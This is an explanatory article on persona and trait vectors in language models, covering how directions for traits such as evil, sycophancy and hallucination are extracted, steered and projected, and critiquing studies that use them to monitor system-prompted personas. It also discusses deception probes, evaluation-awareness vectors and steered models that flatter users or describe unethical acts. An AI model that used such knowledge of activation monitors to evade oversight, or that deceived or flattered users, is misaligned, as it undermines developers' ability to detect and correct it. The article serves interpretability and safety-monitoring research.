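# Tracking system-prompted personas with persona vectors and trait vectors

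## How a character trait is measured inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, which leaves it able to continue the speech of almost any kind of character. They then train it further to answer as a helpful AI assistant by default. Anyone who builds a chatbot on the model can change how it behaves with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. The prompt might ask the model to be encouraging, to flatter the user, or to talk like a pirate. The character the model ends up speaking as is its persona, which may have traits such as sycophancy, malice or altruism.

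The simplest way to learn what a system prompt does is to read the model's replies. Since 2025, researchers have also measured its effect inside the network. They find a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with a trait, then check how far the prompt moves those numbers along it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) proposed this partly as a way to monitor models. Users' instructions, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's safety training) and slow drift over a long conversation can all change a model's character, and developers would like to notice these changes early. The monitor's reliability depends on how researchers find the direction and how they measure movement along it.

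### Activations and the residual stream

A model turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current list. The running total is called the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared channel that the parts of each layer read from and write to. The value of the stream for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token.

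*Before the Choice* (2026) recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B at a single token and obtained 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each. A 200-token reply would produce about 67 million numbers. That is too many to read one by one, so researchers treat each activation as a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions and look for directions that mean something. Their working assumption is that a trait has a direction, and that the activations lie further along it when the model shows more of the trait.

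The activation at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the end of a prompt is computed from the prompt, not the reply.

### Extracting a persona vector

Extracting a trait vector starts with the trait's name and a short description. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) applied the procedure to eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Their extraction of the empathy vector illustrates each step.

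A second language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts. In one pair, the first prompt called for deep understanding and compassion, and the second for detachment and attention to facts alone. Haiku also wrote 40 questions that could be answered in either manner, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under every prompt, giving 400 responses. Because both sides get the same questions, topics such as job loss come up equally often in the warm and cold answers and largely cancel in the subtraction at the end.

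A prompt that asks for a trait does not always get it. A judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, therefore rated each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed empathy. This rating is the trait expression score. Karny and colleagues kept the responses to empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and the responses to unempathetic prompts that scored below 50. For each response they averaged the activations over all its tokens, then averaged across the responses on each side, and subtracted:

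v = (mean activation of responses showing the trait) − (mean activation of responses lacking it)

The result v is the persona vector, or trait vector, and each layer has its own. The same kind of subtraction works for whole characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) defines an axis of that name, which runs from the average of many played characters to the model's default Assistant.

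Other papers have used the same method with some changes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) started from a description of altruism as benefiting others, often to the speaker's disadvantage, and used moral dilemmas as questions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) and *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) added a second rating, for coherence, to keep garbled text out of the averages.

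| Study | Model | Opposed pairs × questions | What the filter keeps | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karny and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5 × 40 | Trait score above 50 on one side, below 50 on the other | 20 |
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | 5 × 50 | Pairs scoring at least 50 on one side and below 50 on the other | 20 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 5 × 20 | Responses above 50 for both the intended persona and coherence | 16 or 20 |
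| Wu and Henriksson | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | 5 × 20 | Responses of at least 50 for both trait and coherence | 20, 32 and 12 |

All four studies used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, so any systematic errors it makes could affect all of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked it against two human raters, each of whom agreed with it on 91% of comparisons. But these comparisons were easy, because each paired a response the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. The agreement shows that the judge can tell a cruel answer from a kind one, but not that a response scoring 60 is reliably crueler than one scoring 50. That finer distinction matters when researchers test whether a reading predicts the strength of a trait.

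Fine-grained scoring matters less for extracting the vectors. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead, the new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old ones. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It also seems to matter little which model writes the prompts. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors extracted with prompts written by small open models were still effective.

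The form of the elicitation matters much more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which have not been trained as assistants and do not reliably follow system prompts. They drew out evil behavior in three other ways: with a description of a malicious character, with example dialogues, and with stories. All three resulting vectors made the model more evil when added to its activations, yet the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. There are therefore several evil vectors, and a prompt could move a model far along one and hardly at all along another.

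Extraction can also fail. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not build an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b in the ordinary way because the model refused to answer whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left no evil responses to average. Other failures are harder to notice, because subtracting two means always yields some vector, even if the individual differences point in very different directions. One check is to measure how closely the individual differences agree with their average. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the vector changes behavior more reliably when they agree more closely.

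### Steering as a test of the vector

Changing behavior is the usual evidence that a vector has to do with its trait at all. In activation steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it away. When Anthropic added the sycophancy vector, the model flattered its user, and when it added the evil vector, the model described unethical acts.

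Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so the test needs controls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random vectors of the same strength, and with vectors built from the same responses after shuffling the labels for which ones showed the trait. Both controls left the trait scores near zero or lowered them, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

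Values of α are not comparable across studies. Wu and Henriksson added the raw difference of means with α = 2, so a longer trait vector shifted the activations more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescaled the vector to the average length of the model's activations, so their coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector half that length.

### Projection, cosine and captured share

Steering writes to the activations. To read from them, a researcher records an activation h and computes its projection, the length of its component along v:

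projection = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of v, written |v|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Let v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the activation without a system prompt is (1, 2), its projection onto v is (1×3 + 2×4) / 5 = 2.2. If a system prompt moves the activation to (4, 3), the projection rises to (4×3 + 3×4) / 5 = 4.8.

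The rise of 2.6 measures only part of the shift the prompt caused. The whole shift is (3, 1), with a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10. The part along v has a squared length of 2.6² = 6.76, so it accounts for 6.76 / 10, or about 68%, of the total squared length. The other 32% is perpendicular to v, so a projection on v doesn't measure it.

Suppose a second prompt shifts the activation by (−3, 4) from the same starting point. The projection again increases, this time by (−9 + 16) / 5 = 1.4. The shift has a squared length of 25, so the captured share is 1.4² / 25, or about 8%. Judged by projection alone, the second prompt had about half the effect of the first, even though it moved the activation further (5 units against 3.2), because most of that movement was perpendicular to the trait vector.

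| | Activation | Projection on v | Cosine with v | Captured share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.98 | |
| First prompt | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Second prompt | (−2, 6) | 3.6 | 0.57 | 8% |
| Steering with α = 0.52 | (2.56, 4.08) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last row shows the starting activation plus 0.52 × v. This activation has the same projection as the first prompt's but is at a different point in the space, so a prompt and a steering vector can produce equal projections without putting the model in the same state.

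The example is misleading because it has only two dimensions, where a random direction captures half of a shift on average. In 5,376 dimensions, a random direction captures about 0.02%, so a share of 8% in a real model would be hundreds of times what chance gives, even though it would leave 92% of the shift unexplained. Most of the variation in activations has little to do with character. Lu and colleagues found that, on ordinary chat replies, the directions along which the characters in their study differed accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in three models. They thought the rest probably reflected content and syntax.

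Some studies report the cosine instead of the projection. It divides by the length of the activation as well:

cosine = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

Making an activation longer or shorter therefore leaves its cosine unchanged. *SPASM* (2026) states this property for a measure of persona drift between pieces of text. In the table, the first prompt more than doubles the projection but lowers the cosine from 0.98 to 0.96. Two teams could correctly report a large rise and a slight fall from the same activations, depending on which measure they used.

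The cosine of the shift is more informative than that of the activation, because its square is the captured share. But a high cosine guarantees little about behavior. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B with a vector that made it give in to cues in the prompt 87% or 88% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 18% without steering. A second vector, whose cosine with the first was about 0.7 (a captured share of roughly half), raised the rate only to 28%, so the half it missed evidently mattered.

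The meaning of "projection" also varies. Sun and Zhang use it for the plain dot product h · v, without dividing by |v|. In the worked example, this would give 11 and 24 instead of the 2.2 and 4.8 from the formula above. The order of the prompts stays the same, but the numbers for two traits can't be compared directly if their vectors have different lengths.

### Layer, token and baseline

The projection also depends on the layer at which a researcher takes it. Persona vectors change direction from layer to layer early in the model, then stay similar across later layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) places this transition at about layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and Henriksson used a layer near the middle of each model. Zeng and colleagues tried several layers and found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. However,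 the best layer for steering may not be the best for reading a trait.

To choose a layer for reading traits, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write system prompts for each trait at five levels, then took the layer where the projections best followed those levels on average. At that layer, the level explained between 73% and 90% of the variance in the projection for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. These fits probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because the search for the best layer relied on the same kind of regression. They also compare the projection with the level set in the prompt, so they don't show how the model then behaved.

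The choice of token has a larger effect on what a reading means. Wu and Henriksson list three options: the mean over the prompt's tokens, the mean over the response's tokens, and the last token of the prompt. Nearly everyone uses the response mean to build the vector, and Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that it gives a stronger signal than prompt tokens do. Researchers differ on which tokens to use for readings. Sun and Zhang average over the response. Karny and colleagues read at the final token of the system prompt, before the user has asked anything, so they apply a vector built from responses to a position that comes before any response.

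Scores read at a single token can be sensitive to how the system prompt is written. Karny and colleagues found that shorter system prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and they needed complete, properly punctuated sentences to get stable values. They suspected that averaging over more tokens added noise, which is an odd explanation for a reading taken at one token. A study that compares a short prompt with a long one may therefore be partly measuring length.

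Trait readings also need a baseline, because activations in one model tend to share a large component whatever the text. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral-7B prompts describing demographic groups and found that the last-token activations nearly all pointed the same way, with an average 0.95 times as long as a typical activation. If the shared component lies partly along v, every prompt will seem to show the trait. Subtracting a baseline removes that component. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the mean activation of 100 assorted words as its baseline. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) subtracts a reference mean and also divides by the standard deviation, so a reading of 2 is two standard deviations above the reference mean.

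Ma and colleagues scale the readings so that 0 is the mean for responses that lack the trait and 1 is the mean for responses that show it. A reading of 0.25 for a neutral prompt then places it a quarter of the way from the first mean to the second. This is easier to interpret than an unscaled reading such as 4.8, but it assumes that a quarter of the distance means a quarter of the trait.

Subtracting the same baseline from two activations doesn't change the difference between their projections, so the first prompt in the example adds 2.6 whatever the baseline. But the baseline does affect cosines. With the starting activation (1, 2) as the baseline, the cosine becomes 0.82 for the first prompt and 0.28 for the second. The choice of baseline also complicated Robbani's study, which correlated distances between groups' activations with distances between the groups' real survey answers. Subtracting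 the mean raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 across all groups, but lowered it within each of the three kinds of group tested, so Robbani treated the gain as an artifact.

### Reading before the response

A model processes its own words as it writes them. If a reply opens with a threat, the activations that follow reflect threatening text, so they tend to lie further along an evil vector that researchers built from similar text. When the projection over a reply agrees with the judge's score, part of that agreement may arise only because both depend on the same words.

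A reading at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem because the model hasn't written any of the reply yet. If the reading predicts the judge's score for the reply, the model's state carried information about the behavior before the reply began, which readings of the response can't establish. *Persona Vectors* reported such a result for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. It uses classifiers to try to predict, before a model starts its written reasoning, whether the model will merely justify an answer hinted at in the prompt.

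An early reading also leaves time to act. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) makes this argument for classifiers that use activations to detect hallucination, the production of false statements. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier scored highest before the first output token, at 0.630 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four tokens later, the score had fallen to 0.601. Methods that use the model's confidence in its output were more accurate, but they can't be used until the model has produced some output. A score of 0.630 is too low for a reliable alarm, and only studies of traits can show whether trait vectors do better.

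An early reading, taken before the reply, is the same for every reply to a given prompt, even though the replies can differ because models usually choose each token partly at random. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) sampled four answers to each prompt, and a score from the prompt alone could not explain why one answer was deceptive and another was not. An early reading may also pick up the wording of the instruction. A system prompt full of words like "cruel" could move the last activation along an evil vector even if the model went on to refuse, and only checking the replies can rule out this error.

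So a study of system prompts has three separate things to establish:

- Does the projection move when the system prompt changes?
- Does the size of the movement predict how strongly the trait shows in the model's behavior?
- How much of the prompt's effect on the activations does the direction capture?

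## System prompts graded from discouraging a trait to demanding it

If a trait vector captures a system prompt's effect on a model, a prompt that encourages the trait more strongly should produce a larger projection onto the vector. Anthropic tested this in August 2025 with evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging to encouraging it, and paired them with various user questions. They then compared the projection for each pairing with the model's reply.

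Before the reply began, each vector activated on the prompts that led the model to show the corresponding trait. Anthropic concluded that the vector predicts which persona the model is about to adopt. But the activation could also reflect the system prompt's instruction, because in this experiment prompts that encouraged a trait more strongly also tended to produce more of it.

### How closely the projection follows the instruction

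Karny and colleagues measured how closely the projections follow the grades, using the five-level prompts they had used to choose a layer. Each trait had 25 prompts, five per level, and each prompt was three sentences long. The R² of a straight line fitted to the levels and projections is the share of the variance in the projections that the level accounts for. It is 1 if all 25 points lie on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variance.

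| Traits | R² | Correlation (square root of R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 | about 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Even an R² of 0.34 is well above chance, since 25 unrelated points would give an average of about 0.04. But it is too low to order prompts reliably. If the points are normally distributed around the line, two hallucination prompts one level apart would be ranked in the wrong order about 36% of the time, compared with about 7% for a trait with an R² of 0.90.

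Karny and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak hallucination result. Empathy and formality have clear verbal opposites, but hallucination does not, and it is hard to produce on demand, so the responses used to build the vector were probably more mixed. They also suspect that the model refused more often when a prompt asked for an unsafe trait, which left fewer examples. That explanation fits poorly with toxicity, which was in the top group even though a safety-trained model would be expected to refuse it. Another possible reason is that a model told to invent facts is in a different state from one that gets a fact wrong without being told to. Anthropic's researchers have also asked whether linear methods work less well for some traits than for others.

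The R² values relate projections to instructions, not to replies, so they could be high even where the grades made no difference to behavior. For example, if Llama answered with the same warmth under every empathy prompt from level 3 upward, the projections could still rise steadily from 3 to 5, and R² would be just as high. The researchers could have checked for this by scoring the replies with GPT-4.1-mini, which had already scored the responses used to build the vectors.

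A smaller concern is that the layer was chosen on the same 200 prompts used to report R². This probably inflated the results only slightly, since one layer had to serve all eight traits. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and reporting R² on the other half would have removed the doubt without requiring more prompts.

Shorter prompts tend to score higher. This could not affect the regression, because the graded prompts all had the same number of sentences, but it can distort the common scale on which Karny and colleagues put the traits. They had Haiku write prompts of one to five sentences for the extreme ends of each trait, then divided all scores by the most extreme values these prompts reached. If the shortest prompts set the ends of the scale, a five-sentence prompt that asks for as much empathy as Haiku's one-sentence prompt will get a lower score.

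The scores may be sensitive to punctuation because they are read from the prompt's last token, which is usually a period in a punctuated prompt and a word in an unpunctuated one. In their user study, Karny and colleagues required prompts to have at least 100 characters and proper grammar. The R² values thus describe tidy prompts of equal length, whereas many real system prompts are untidy and vary in length.

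The same team repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), using Llama-3.1-8B and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten prompts at each of ten levels, and the researchers tested each prompt with 20 questions. They took the reading at the last token of the user's message, immediately before the reply. R² was at least 0.90 for every trait.

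That is a clear improvement, although the list no longer included hallucination, the trait that had done worst. The other two weaknesses remained. The team picked layer 11 because it gave the highest R², and the target was again the level in the instructions. Three raters guessed the level of 60 of the prompts and missed by an average of one point on the ten-point scale. But they read the system prompts, not Llama's replies, so their accuracy shows that Sonnet can write a prompt that conveys the intended level. Llama may not behave at that level when given the prompt.

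### Projections as the standard for human judgment

Karny and colleagues built these scores to show them to people. In the 2025 study, 80 participants each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. They guessed how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, then talked with it for ten minutes. About half saw a circular chart of the chatbot's projections before the conversation.

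Karny and colleagues split each trait into its two poles, such as funny and serious, which made 16 scores. They dropped "toxic" because it showed no activation. On 11 of the other 15, the participants' guesses differed significantly from the projections. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the projections indicated, and far less serious. The researchers treated the projections as "ground truth" and concluded that users misjudge the chatbots they design.

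That conclusion holds only if the projections are right, and the regressions against instructed levels can't establish that they are. The pattern of the errors also gives reason to doubt them. For empathy, guesses and projections had a correlation of 0.68, so they largely matched on which prompts were more empathetic but differed on the amount. The amount depends on where the scale has its zero and its maximum. The score subtracts no baseline, and the maximum comes from prompts that Haiku made as extreme as it could. An offset from either source would look like a bias shared by all the participants. Karny and colleagues raise a related concern, that converting coarse ratings to the projection's scale may have made people's guesses look more extreme than they were.

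The chart's only measurable effect was to raise viewers' trust in the chatbot from 5.13 to 5.60 on a seven-point scale. Viewers revised their prompts no more often than the control group, ended up with chatbots that had similar scores, and felt no better able to predict unintended behavior. Higher trust is a doubtful benefit when nobody has checked the chart's scores against what the chatbot does. In the chart's favor, one participant who had asked for truth and honesty saw a low honesty score and then received false information from the chatbot.

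The 2026 study used the same standard with 246 participants, who rated six traits from −10 to 10. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and measured the typical distance (root mean square error) between the ratings and the projections. In the first session, when nobody saw a chart, the error before the conversation was 0.57 for a chatbot with an ordinary assistant prompt and 0.63 for one with a role-play prompt. After ten minutes of conversation, the error against the average projection was 0.64 and 0.69, so people agreed less with the projections once they had seen how the chatbot behaved.

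Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people can't infer a model's underlying state from its replies alone. It could equally be evidence that the projections don't describe the replies. To tell which, independent judges would need to score the transcripts, which the study didn't include. Participants who saw a chart in the second session came closer to the projections than those who didn't, though the effect was modest (Cohen's *d* = 0.36). The chart may have taught them something about the chatbot, or they may have adopted the numbers they saw. Karny and colleagues reject the second explanation because participants had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. But someone who has watched six readings change for ten minutes can make a fair guess at their averages without any insight into the model.

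Individual cases are open to interpretation. Participant P224 asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The empathy projection was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues concede that the replies read as supportive on the surface, but they count the rating as the participant's error. If empathy means what a reader finds in the text, the projection was wrong instead.

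P146 had the opposite experience. This participant saw only a static chart, computed from the system prompt, which put the chatbot slightly on the empathetic side (0.08), but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The researchers went on recording projections in the background, just before each reply, and these matched P146's impression. After a question about retirement accounts, the empathy score fell to −0.65, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. In simulated conversations, a single user message shifted a trait score by 0.23 to 0.25 on average, which suggests that a reading of the system prompt alone can go out of date within a few messages.

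A third participant, P229, asked about politics and retirement savings and also got strongly negative empathy scores. All three conversations were at least partly about practical or impersonal matters, so the empathy projection may reflect the topic as well as the chatbot's manner. Three conversations are too few to separate the two.

### The instruction and the trait

These doubts rest on an objection that applies equally to Anthropic's experiment and to Karny and colleagues' work. The researchers build the vector from responses to prompts that tell the model to show a trait, then test it on other prompts that do the same. A vector that tracked only whether the prompt asks for empathy would pass this test.

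*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a 2026 paper on detecting deception, contains an unusually clear case of the problem. It describes a classifier that learns from pairs of examples in which the model's response is the same factual statement, word for word, and only the system prompt differs. One prompt calls for honesty and the other for dishonesty. The classifier is trained to identify from the activations which prompt preceded the response. Its designers hope that it will learn the model's intention to deceive, but strictly speaking, the label it learns to predict is the instruction, and the model has not deceived anyone in either example.

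Persona vectors are better protected, because a judge discards responses that don't match the instruction. An evil instruction that the model ignored therefore doesn't affect the evil average. But in the responses that remain, every evil reply comes from an evil instruction and every kind reply from a kind one, so the difference between the two averages contains both the behavior and the instruction, in unknown proportions. Comparing evil and non-evil replies under the same evil prompt would hold the instruction constant, but the filter discards the non-evil ones.

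Steering doesn't settle whether the vector represents the persona or the instruction to adopt it, either. Adding a persona vector changes how the model behaves, so the vector captures more than vocabulary. But adding a direction that represented "I have been told to be evil" might well make an obedient model act evil too. Anthropic's researchers instead favor the view that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many tokens, which would let a vector built from finished replies also detect the persona just before a reply starts. They describe the mechanism as unclear, and both accounts lead to the same prediction when the model obeys the prompt.

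The usual safeguard is to test the vector on held-out prompts or questions, meaning ones that were not used to build it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for instance, used 20 questions for extraction and another 20 for evaluation. Held-out questions guard against a vector that has picked up the subject matter of particular questions, such as job loss or lost wallets, and held-out system prompts guard against one that depends on particular phrases. Neither separates the trait from the instruction about it, because the new prompts still name or describe the trait. In both of Karny and colleagues' studies, the same model wrote the prompts for the vectors and the graded prompts for the test, so even the phrasing may have been less new than it looks.

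An experiment on a different concept shows that new questions contribute little. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined vectors for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it. Like persona vectors, these are differences of means, in this case between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks in every pair. Vectors from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while vectors from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a pair's vector almost perfectly.

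By this measure, the 40 questions per trait in Karny and colleagues' extraction matter much less than the five pairs of system prompts. Averaging over five pairs does help. If trait prompts disagreed with each other as much as Noël's wordings did, two vectors that each averaged five independent pairs would have a cosine of about 0.75 (5 × 0.37 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.37). This rough estimate comes from another concept, and trait prompts may well agree better. But a cosine of about 0.7 can be too low in practice. The two steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B had about that cosine, and one worked while the other mostly didn't.

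Noël's wordings also changed the conclusions. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found correlations between size and score from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. With one pair of wordings, the scores ranked the models with a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited tasks would have raised that to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. These estimates rest on only four models and differed in two other model families, but wording mattered more than tasks in all three families.

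Noël's other check would be easy to apply to graded prompts. It builds a control vector from the same material but randomly reverses the sign of each item's difference, so the vector no longer points consistently toward evaluation. In four models, each tested with two prompt formats, these control vectors reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. This is partly because the test items were easy to sort without using the concept of evaluation. A classifier that only counted words separated them with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect.

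The level of a graded system prompt can also be estimated from its text alone. In the follow-up by Karny and colleagues, three raters who saw only the prompts recovered the levels with an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.90 or more for the projections. Since the raters did about as well without the model, a high R² against the instructed level shows that the activations reflect what the prompt says, which is unsurprising.

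A stricter test uses prompts that don't mention the trait. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures the effects of steering on prompts that give a behavior an occasion to surface without naming it. It accepts candidate prompts only if steering toward a behavior changes that behavior's rating on them by at least 1.5 times the largest effect that steering toward one behavior has on another's rating. To test sycophancy this way, one could show the model a user's weak business plan and ask for comments, with no instruction to flatter or to be frank. If the projection before the reply then predicted the amount of flattery, the wording of an instruction could not be the cause.

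### Differences between prompts and differences within one

Scoring the replies would fix the largest gap in Karny and colleagues' regressions, but a correlation between projection and judged behavior can still mislead when it pools several system prompts. Suppose a researcher asks three questions under a prompt that discourages a trait and three more under a prompt that demands it, and gets these results:

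| System prompt | Projection | Trait expression score |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages the trait | 1 | 10 |
| Discourages the trait | 2 | 0 |
| Discourages the trait | 3 | 10 |
| Demands the trait | 7 | 90 |
| Demands the trait | 8 | 80 |
| Demands the trait | 9 | 90 |

The correlation between projection and trait score is 0.96 over all six rows, but 0 within the discouraging prompt and 0 within the demanding one. The projection separates the two prompts but carries no linear information about which replies under the same prompt will show more of the trait. Anyone who could read the system prompt would have predicted the scores just as well.

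The pooled correlation can be high even when the correlation within each prompt is negative. If the scores were 10, 5 and 0 under the first prompt and 90, 85 and 80 under the second, the pooled correlation would still be 0.93. But the correlation within each prompt would be −1, so the replies with the highest projections under each prompt would show the trait least.

To check for this, a researcher can subtract each prompt's mean projection and mean score from that prompt's rows, then correlate what is left. In the table, the projections become −1, 0 and 1 under both prompts, and the scores become 3.3, −6.7 and 3.3. Their products add up to zero, so the correlation is zero.

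Whether the correlation between prompts or within a prompt matters more depends on the use. Someone screening new system prompts before release needs projections that rank the prompts by the behavior they cause, so the correlation between prompts matters. A company that runs a chatbot with one fixed system prompt needs to know which of its thousands of conversations are turning sycophantic, and only the correlation within a prompt helps with that. Anthropic presents persona vectors as a tool for watching conversations as they unfold. Its plot of the graded prompts has one dot for each question, colored by system prompt. Its summary, that the vector activates on prompts for which the model responds in an evil fashion, could be true even if all the agreement came from differences between system prompts.

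Karny and colleagues' regressions can't test this point. In the 2025 study, each system prompt had a single reading, taken before any question, so nothing varied within a prompt. In the 2026 study, each prompt came with 20 questions, but all 20 had the same instructed level, so the correlation with that level within a prompt is undefined.

Trait scores usually vary between replies under the same system prompt, so there is something to predict within a prompt. Zeng and colleagues kept detailed records for 22 traits, with about 200 replies per condition. Without steering, the standard deviation of trait scores within a condition averaged about 12 points out of 100. Some of that spread may come from inconsistent scoring by the judge, but much of it presumably comes from real differences between replies to different questions.

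A weak correlation within a prompt can occur even when the vector tracks the trait well, because the replies may barely differ in how strongly they show it. If a prompt demands evil so forcefully that every reply scores between 95 and 100, the judge's errors will be larger than the real differences between replies. Prompts in the middle of the scale are more informative because the model shows the trait on some questions and not on others. This is the best reason to grade prompts. Two extreme prompts can produce a high pooled correlation but reveal nothing else, whereas a prompt at level 3 tests whether the projection tracks differences between replies to the same prompt.

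### Traits that prompts cannot raise

A graded scale also assumes that the model follows each prompt. Zeng and colleagues tested how far this holds for 53 traits in four groups: the manner of a clinician, general style and disposition, the manner of an elementary school teacher, and the conduct of an AI agent working on tasks. They tried to extract a vector for each trait in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, then added the vectors at increasing strengths and had a judge score the replies from 0 to 100.

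A trait counted as *natural* if the unsteered model scored at least 70 on it and the strongest steering added at most 10 points. A trait that started below 70 was *steerable* if steering added at least 10 points and *intractable* if it added at most 10. A trait was also intractable if extraction produced nothing usable.

| Group | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
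|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and no vector for evil |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Prompts that encourage such traits will probably raise their scores little, even if they move the projection, because the scores are already near the top. A useful test would therefore have to rely on prompts that discourage the trait.

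Steering had its largest effects on styles that an assistant normally avoids. Hallucination was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, where the vector added 39 points on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, projections for hallucination followed Karny and colleagues' graded prompts less closely than those for any other trait tested. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a trait can be easy to steer and still be hard to measure from projections.

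The labels are coarse, and moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changes as many as ten of them per model. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains may not be specific to the trait. They used gpt-oss-20b to judge both models' replies, including its own. Its scores produced curves similar to GPT-4.1-mini's when both judged a third model, but only on three traits.

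The failure with evil in gpt-oss-20b does not depend on any cutoff, because the model's refusals left no evil replies to average. The standard method can find a direction only for traits that a model will act out on request, so gpt-oss-20b may still have an internal direction for evil. Other collections of trait vectors have the same limit. Lu and colleagues, for example, kept a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart, which excludes any trait that a model refuses to act out. Published results on how well projections follow prompts therefore come from traits that the models did act out.

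The standard method gives no evil vector for gpt-oss-20b. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants an alarm for evil behavior, since a model that refuses a plain instruction to be evil might still behave badly in some other situation. It also prevents a useful test of whether projections track the instruction or the behavior. On a graded scale of evil prompts, gpt-oss-20b would refuse the strongest and behave harmlessly under the weakest, so its judged behavior would stay near zero as the instruction grew harsher. A projection that tracked the instruction would rise along that scale, while one that tracked the behavior would stay level.

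## Altruistic and selfish instructions in economic games

A judge's score measures how a reply reads. In an economic game the model also makes a decision, such as how many dollars to give away, so researchers can check whether a prompt that raises the projection changes that decision. Sun and Zhang ran six such games with Qwen 2.5-7B.

In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, so economists usually treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. People give about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis cited by Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?* The other five games were:

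- **Trust Game:** the model sends part of $100 to another player, the amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return.
- **Ultimatum Game:** the model proposes a split of $100, and both players get nothing if the other rejects it.
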